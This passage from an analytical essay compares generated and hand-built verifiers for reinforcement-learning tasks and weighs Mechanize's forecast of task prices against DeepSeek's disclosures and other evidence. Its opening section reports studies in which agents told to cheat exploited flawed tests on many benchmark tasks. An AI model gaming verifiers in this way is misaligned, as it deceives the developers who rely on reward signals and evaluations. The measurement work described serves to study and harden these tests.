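| OpenThoughts-TB-dev | Not stated | 70 | 12.9% |

Zeng and colleagues, who include most of the same researchers, count 409 exploitable tasks in their account of the attack. Of these, 238 are from SETA, still about 17% of its tasks, but 171 are from the other four collections, about 35% of their tasks after removing duplicates. For Terminal-Bench 2.0 they report 47 exploitable tasks instead of 14. Both papers report exactly 3,632 successful exploits, so they probably count the same data in different ways, but neither explains the difference.

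By either count, the generated collection resisted the attack about as well as the hand-built ones, or better. This doesn't show which kind of verifier is better, because the collections contain different tasks. A simple task may leave fewer ways to cheat, and an agent that finds a task easy may do it honestly even when told to cheat. The attack also doesn't measure how often the tests reject good work.

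Zhang's study is fairer in that it compares two sets of tests for the same tasks. He examined all 2,821 rewarded programs from his first model that passed the original tests but failed the generated ones. About 48% were definitely wrong, so the original tests had accepted incorrect programs. He attributed most of the rest to causes such as generated tests that rejected correct code or used invalid inputs. But there were 35 times as many generated tests as original ones, so the difference between the two sets' mistakes may reflect the number of tests more than who wrote them.

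Hand-built verifiers also vary widely in how often they can be exploited. Rajan attacked several newer benchmarks with a single model, making at most a few attempts per task. He found exploitable tests in 23 of 100 tasks from a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro, 9 of 112 from DeepSWE and 2 of 62 from Terminal-Bench 4.1.

A fair comparison would have people and models write verifiers for the same tasks on the same budget, then run both sets on the same correct and incorrect attempts. Training a model with each set would show whether the differences affect the trained model. None of these studies made this comparison. The result would probably depend on the budget, since engineers spent an average of about 50 minutes on each SWE-bench Pro task they repaired or retired, while automatically hardening a SETA task cost $1.65.

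## The forecast that cheap generated tasks would waste compute

How much a laboratory should spend on building and checking a task depends on how much compute it will use to train on that task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argued in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that training was becoming too expensive to combine with cheap tasks. They published this forecast in August 2025 for their company, Mechanize, which sells hand-built environments. They predicted that within about a year, laboratories would pay a few thousand dollars per task to train their flagship models. They also expected laboratories to move away from procedurally generated tasks and tasks made by large numbers of low-paid contractors, and to rely more on experts who spend months on the work.

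### How Mechanize reached $2,400

Erdil and colleagues started with the length of a rollout. An attempt at a SWE-bench Verified task took about 20,000 tokens, and newer training tasks already took about 100,000. Epoch AI had found that lengths were growing about fivefold a year, so they expected 500,000 tokens a year later. They priced these at $15 per million, which xAI charged for output from its Grok 4 model, and assumed 64 rollouts per task, as in the training of DeepSeek-R1:

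500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 × 64 = $480.

Laboratories use the same task in several research and production runs. Assuming five uses, the total is $2,400.

Erdil and colleagues argue that it would make little sense to pay only $100 for a task that will use $2,400 of compute, because a poor task wastes most of that compute. They recommend prices close to the cost of the compute. With 100,000-token rollouts, using a task five times cost $480 in compute, and they put the minimum sensible price for a task at that time at about $500. Their forecast therefore depends on rollouts getting five times longer and on laboratories spending about as much on a task as on the compute to train with it.

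### Price and cost

The price customers pay for Grok 4 can be far more than it costs xAI to run the model. Erdil and colleagues use this price as an opportunity cost, since a laboratory could sell the compute to customers instead of using it for training. This is reasonable if the laboratory is short of compute and could sell all of it at the full price.

Laboratories sell many tokens for much less than list price, however. In *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, 许 reports a July 2026 discussion in which SemiAnalysis analysts said that a $200 monthly subscription could buy usage worth about $8,000 at Anthropic's list prices, or $12,000 at OpenAI's. They estimated Anthropic's margin on sales at list price at 85% or more. At that margin, the $2,400 worth of tokens for Mechanize's task would cost at most $360 to produce. They also calculated that the Anthropic subscription stops making money when customers use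 about 10% of their allowance, and the OpenAI subscription when they use about 5.7%. These figures imply a higher cost of 25% to 29% of list price, or $600 to $700 for the same task.

The sum has other errors that partly offset each other. It applies the output price to the whole transcript, although much of a coding transcript is usually files and test results that the model only reads. But it leaves out the compute for updating the model's weights after the rollouts.

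### How much better a hand-built task has to be

Erdil and colleagues treat data and compute as complements, meaning that a lot of one is of little use without enough of the other. Suppose a laboratory can buy a hand-built task for $1,000 or generate one for $4, and will spend $2,400 on compute for either. The total cost is $3,400 for the hand-built task and $2,404 for the generated one, so the hand-built task is the better choice if it is at least about 1.4 times as useful. If the compute costs only $72, the totals are $1,072 and $76, and the hand-built task has to be about 14 times as useful.

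| Change to Mechanize's sum | Compute for one run | Compute for five uses | How many times as useful the $1,000 task must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $480 | $2,400 | 1.4 |
| Tokens cost 15% of the list price | $72 | $360 | 3.7 |
| 100,000 tokens per rollout | $96 | $480 | 3.1 |
| 16 rollouts instead of 64 | $120 | $600 | 2.6 |
| 100,000 tokens, at 15% of the list price | $14 | $72 | 14 |
| 2.5 million tokens per rollout | $2,400 | $12,000 | 1.1 |

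The last row extends the growth in rollout length by another year. If rollouts get that long, the price of a task hardly matters and even a small improvement in quality is worth paying for. This is the strongest part of Mechanize's argument, and it doesn't depend on the exact figure of $2,400.

The argument doesn't establish that laboratories should spend equal amounts on tasks and compute, though. Suppose a task's usefulness grows with its price c in proportion to cᵃ, and training on it costs k. A fixed budget buys a number of tasks proportional to 1/(c + k), so the best price is the one that maximizes cᵃ/(c + k), which is

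c = ak / (1 − a).

If a = 0.5, the laboratory should spend as much on the task as on compute. If a = 0.1, extra spending improves quality only slightly, and the laboratory should spend a ninth as much on the task as on compute, or about $270 when compute costs $2,400. In both cases the best amount to spend on the task rises in proportion to spending on compute, as Erdil and colleagues predict, but that amount also depends on a, which they did not estimate.

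### Spending more on generated tasks

Instead of paying people to write tasks, a laboratory that wants to spend $1,000 per task could have a model write many, attempt each one repeatedly, look for faults in the verifiers and keep only the best tasks. Erdil and colleagues assume that procedural generation reduces variety and weakens the reward signal. That criticism is fair for templates that only fill in new numbers, but it applies less well to a model that writes a new environment each time.

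The published costs of generation are low, from less than three cents for a SWE-smith bug to $27.30 for a SkillSynth terminal task, but they can leave out much of the cost of getting a usable task. *AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) generated small game-like worlds for an average of $4.12 each. A model turned a theme into a set of rules, and coding agents wrote and repaired the program. The system then checked that the game ran and could produce valid levels. It also checked that a weaker model did not consistently outscore a stronger one, because that would suggest the rewards were close to random. Only 65 of the 100 themes produced an environment that passed. If $4.12 is the average over all 100, each usable environment cost $6.34.

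People reviewed 25 of the themes before generation, and 80% of those passed, compared with 60% of the unreviewed themes. By the same calculation, review lowered the cost of a usable environment from $7.22 to $4.35, but paying a reviewer for a few minutes would cancel that saving. The reviewed sample is also small.

AutoEnv's checks do not show that an environment is good for training. Zhang and colleagues used the environments mainly as a benchmark, and some agents scored above 100% because the generated estimate of the highest possible score was too low.

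Filtering tasks by difficulty can cost more than generating them. At Mechanize's figure of $7.50 per rollout, the 100 attempts that DeepSeek used to screen each synthetic task would cost $750, which is within the usual price range for a hand-built task. Some of those attempts can also be used for training, so the extra cost may be smaller.

### DeepSeek's generated tasks

DeepSeek published its account of these tasks in December 2025, less than four months after the forecast. It had spent more than 10% of its pre-training cost on reinforcement learning, so it had good reason to avoid poor tasks. *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists four kinds:

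| Kind of task | Number | Environment | Source of the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 50,275 | Real search tools | Models |
| Repository repair | 24,667 | Real code and tests | Existing bug reports |
| Code interpreter | 5,908 | Real notebook software | Existing problems |
| General tool use | 4,417 | Generated | Models |

Models wrote the instructions for 64% of the tasks, but only 5% of the tasks had fully generated environments. DeepSeek used existing software where it was available and generated environments for other kinds of work.

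One generated task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, that day's two restaurants must cost less than 350 yuan in total and have ratings of at least 4.0, and the attraction must cost less than 120 yuan. The limits are looser for cheaper hotels. Like EvoEnv's subset-sum puzzles, the task is harder to solve than to check. The reference solution could not read the database directly and relied on the same tools the solver can use, so those tools are sufficient to solve the task.

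The instruction still has a small mistake that a person could easily have made. It gives one set of limits for hotels that cost 500 to 800 yuan and another for those that cost 200 to 500, so both apply to a hotel that costs exactly 500.

To test whether the tasks were hard enough, DeepSeek gave 50 of them to several models. The experimental version of V3.2 that had helped generate them solved 12% on the first attempt and 26% within four attempts, so a model can write tasks that it usually fails. GPT-5 solved 62% and 82%, so about 41 of the 50 were possible, at least according to their own verifiers.

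DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to train a fine-tuned version of the model on the generated tool-use tasks alone. Its scores rose substantially on τ²-bench, MCP-Universe and MCP-Mark, another test of work with real services. Reinforcement learning on only search and code did not improve these scores. This is good evidence against the view that generated tasks are too low in quality to be worth the compute. But DeepSeek didn't compare the generated tasks with hand-built tool-use tasks, so we can't tell from this experiment whether $1,000 tasks would have been several times as useful.

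### Greenblatt's more gradual view

Ryan Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (September 2025) that better environments were unlikely to push AI progress far above trend. Some people had expected progress to speed up suddenly once laboratories had good environments. Greenblatt thought that better environments had already driven a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so further improvements would be needed just to keep the trend going.

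He also doubted that there would be a sudden threshold at which models could build their own environments, because they can do part of the work before they can do all of it. That help was probably already affecting progress. He guessed that engineers take a few days to build a good new class of environments. To do the same mostly on its own, a model might need to complete 24-hour tasks at least 80% of the time, which he expected in about three years.

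That estimate may be too slow. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the length of tasks models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months previously. Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks. These figures may use a lower success rate than Greenblatt's 80%, so it's unclear how close models are to his threshold. His expectation of gradual improvement has held up well, since models were writing simple games and databases before they could build convincing copies of complex products.

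Greenblatt agreed with Mechanize that a laboratory could reasonably spend about as much on an environment as on the compute to train with it, at least to within a factor of ten. But he estimated that this compute would cost $10 to $1,000 per task, assuming 100 to 1,000 rollouts at $0.10 to $1 each. Mechanize's five uses amount to 320 rollouts, so the two estimates differ mainly in the cost of each rollout, which Mechanize put at $7.50. Greenblatt later said Mechanize had probably overestimated average spending a year ahead by a factor of ten or more, although he agreed with the direction.

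Greenblatt also pointed out that people often build environments in batches, with one piece of work producing many similar tasks. This makes the cost per task hard to define. Barber and Denain report prices of about $20,000 for a copy of a website and around $300,000 for a good copy of a product like Slack. If each copy supported 300 tasks, the website copy would add about $67 to the cost of each task, and the Slack copy would add $1,000.

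### Prices and spending since the forecast

Hand-built tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000, according to Barber and Denain's interviews in early 2026. Complex software tasks could cost $20,000, but rarely did. Most of the usual range is below the few thousand dollars that Mechanize had predicted for later that year, and the bottom of the range fits Greenblatt's lower estimate.

Price is also an imperfect measure of quality. Two founders told Barber and Denain that a laboratory pays four to five times as much to be the only buyer. The same task might therefore cost $500 without exclusive rights and $2,000 to $2,500 with them.

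According to SemiAnalysis, by July 2026 laboratories were paying more than $10,000 for the best software engineering tasks, which can take an engineer a full day to design. That is well above Mechanize's forecast, but it is the price at the top of the market. Coding also brings in more than 70% of the leading laboratories' API revenue, so they have more reason to pay for coding tasks than for most others. The forecast can't be checked for a typical task without an average price.

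Estimates of total spending vary even more. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. In *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, Wing VC estimates that Anthropic spends tens of millions of dollars a year with coding and computer-use vendors, and forecasts that laboratories' spending will grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even if Anthropic's spending started at $90 million and grew fivefold, it would reach only $450 million, less than half of $1 billion. SemiAnalysis estimates the leading laboratories' combined budget for 2026 at over $10 billion.

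Sales figures suggest the market did grow quickly. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, the interviewer says one seller's annualized revenue rose from $1 billion to $2 billion in about four months. Some of that revenue may come from other kinds of data work.

Compute still costs much more than environments. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts that company's spending alone at nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That includes the cost of serving customers, so it can't be compared directly with the cost of training. Barber and Denain expected spending on compute to far exceed spending on environments, and cited a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2026. If the $10 billion estimate for environments is right, the difference is smaller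 than they expected. Higher spending on environments doesn't have to mean higher prices per task, since $10 billion could buy a million tasks at $10,000 each or ten million at $1,000 each.

The interviews support Mechanize's concern about quality more clearly than its prediction about price. One founder said that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is hard. Another interviewee wondered how to make sure that contractors weren't just using language models. A laboratory researcher complained that many companies have a model write a buggy copy of a website, which is useless for training. Compute can be wasted on cheaply generated tasks and also on tasks bought from people who pass off a model's work as their own.

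### What laboratories disclosed

Several developers expanded task generation after the forecast. Alibaba's *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (October 2025) describes a fully automatic pipeline that produced data for every stage of training a 30-billion-parameter research agent, without costly human annotation. *QUEST* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter agent, trained on fully synthetic research tasks, that did better overall than other recent open-weight agents on eight benchmarks and approached or beat some closed ones. Research questions are unusually well suited to generation because a document can supply the answer, so these results don't show that the same approach would work for, say, managing a company's servers. Developers such as IQuest Research have also generated office tasks.

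VentureBeat reported that MiniMax used earlier versions of its M2.7 model to build an agent system that could manage data pipelines, training environments and evaluations. For its M4 model, released in December 2026, MiniMax used 20% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. It trained specialist models in 28 domains and then merged them. The environments it reports came largely from the company's own work, so people remained an important source of tasks.

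MiniMax's plans make task quality more important. MiniMax's *Forge V2.0* (2026) describes training with a context window of a million tokens, twice the length of the rollouts in Mechanize's calculation. According to 有机大橘子's *测了两天，简单来说一说MiniMax M4吧* (2026), the company plans to raise reinforcement learning compute from 20% to 50% of pre-training compute. If pre-training compute and the number of tasks stayed the same, each task would use two and a half times as much compute.

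Anthropic has said more about how its models write code than about how it gets training tasks. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged. That figure covers all merged code, so the share for training environments could be higher or lower. People still had an important role in deciding what counted as success. In one research project, Claude agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. Anthropic also warns that human review will slow development if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it. Environment sellers describe a similar problem with quality control.

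Mechanize was therefore right that laboratories would pay much more for the best tasks, but developers that describe their training still generate tasks and combine them with real software and human work, as DeepSeek did. The leading US laboratories' practices are harder to judge because public figures do not show what they pay for tasks on average, what share of their tasks people built, or how much they spend on filtering and repairing generated ones. The high prices could mean that hand-built tasks are much more useful than generated ones, or that laboratories buy them only for the few kinds of work their own generators can't yet cover.
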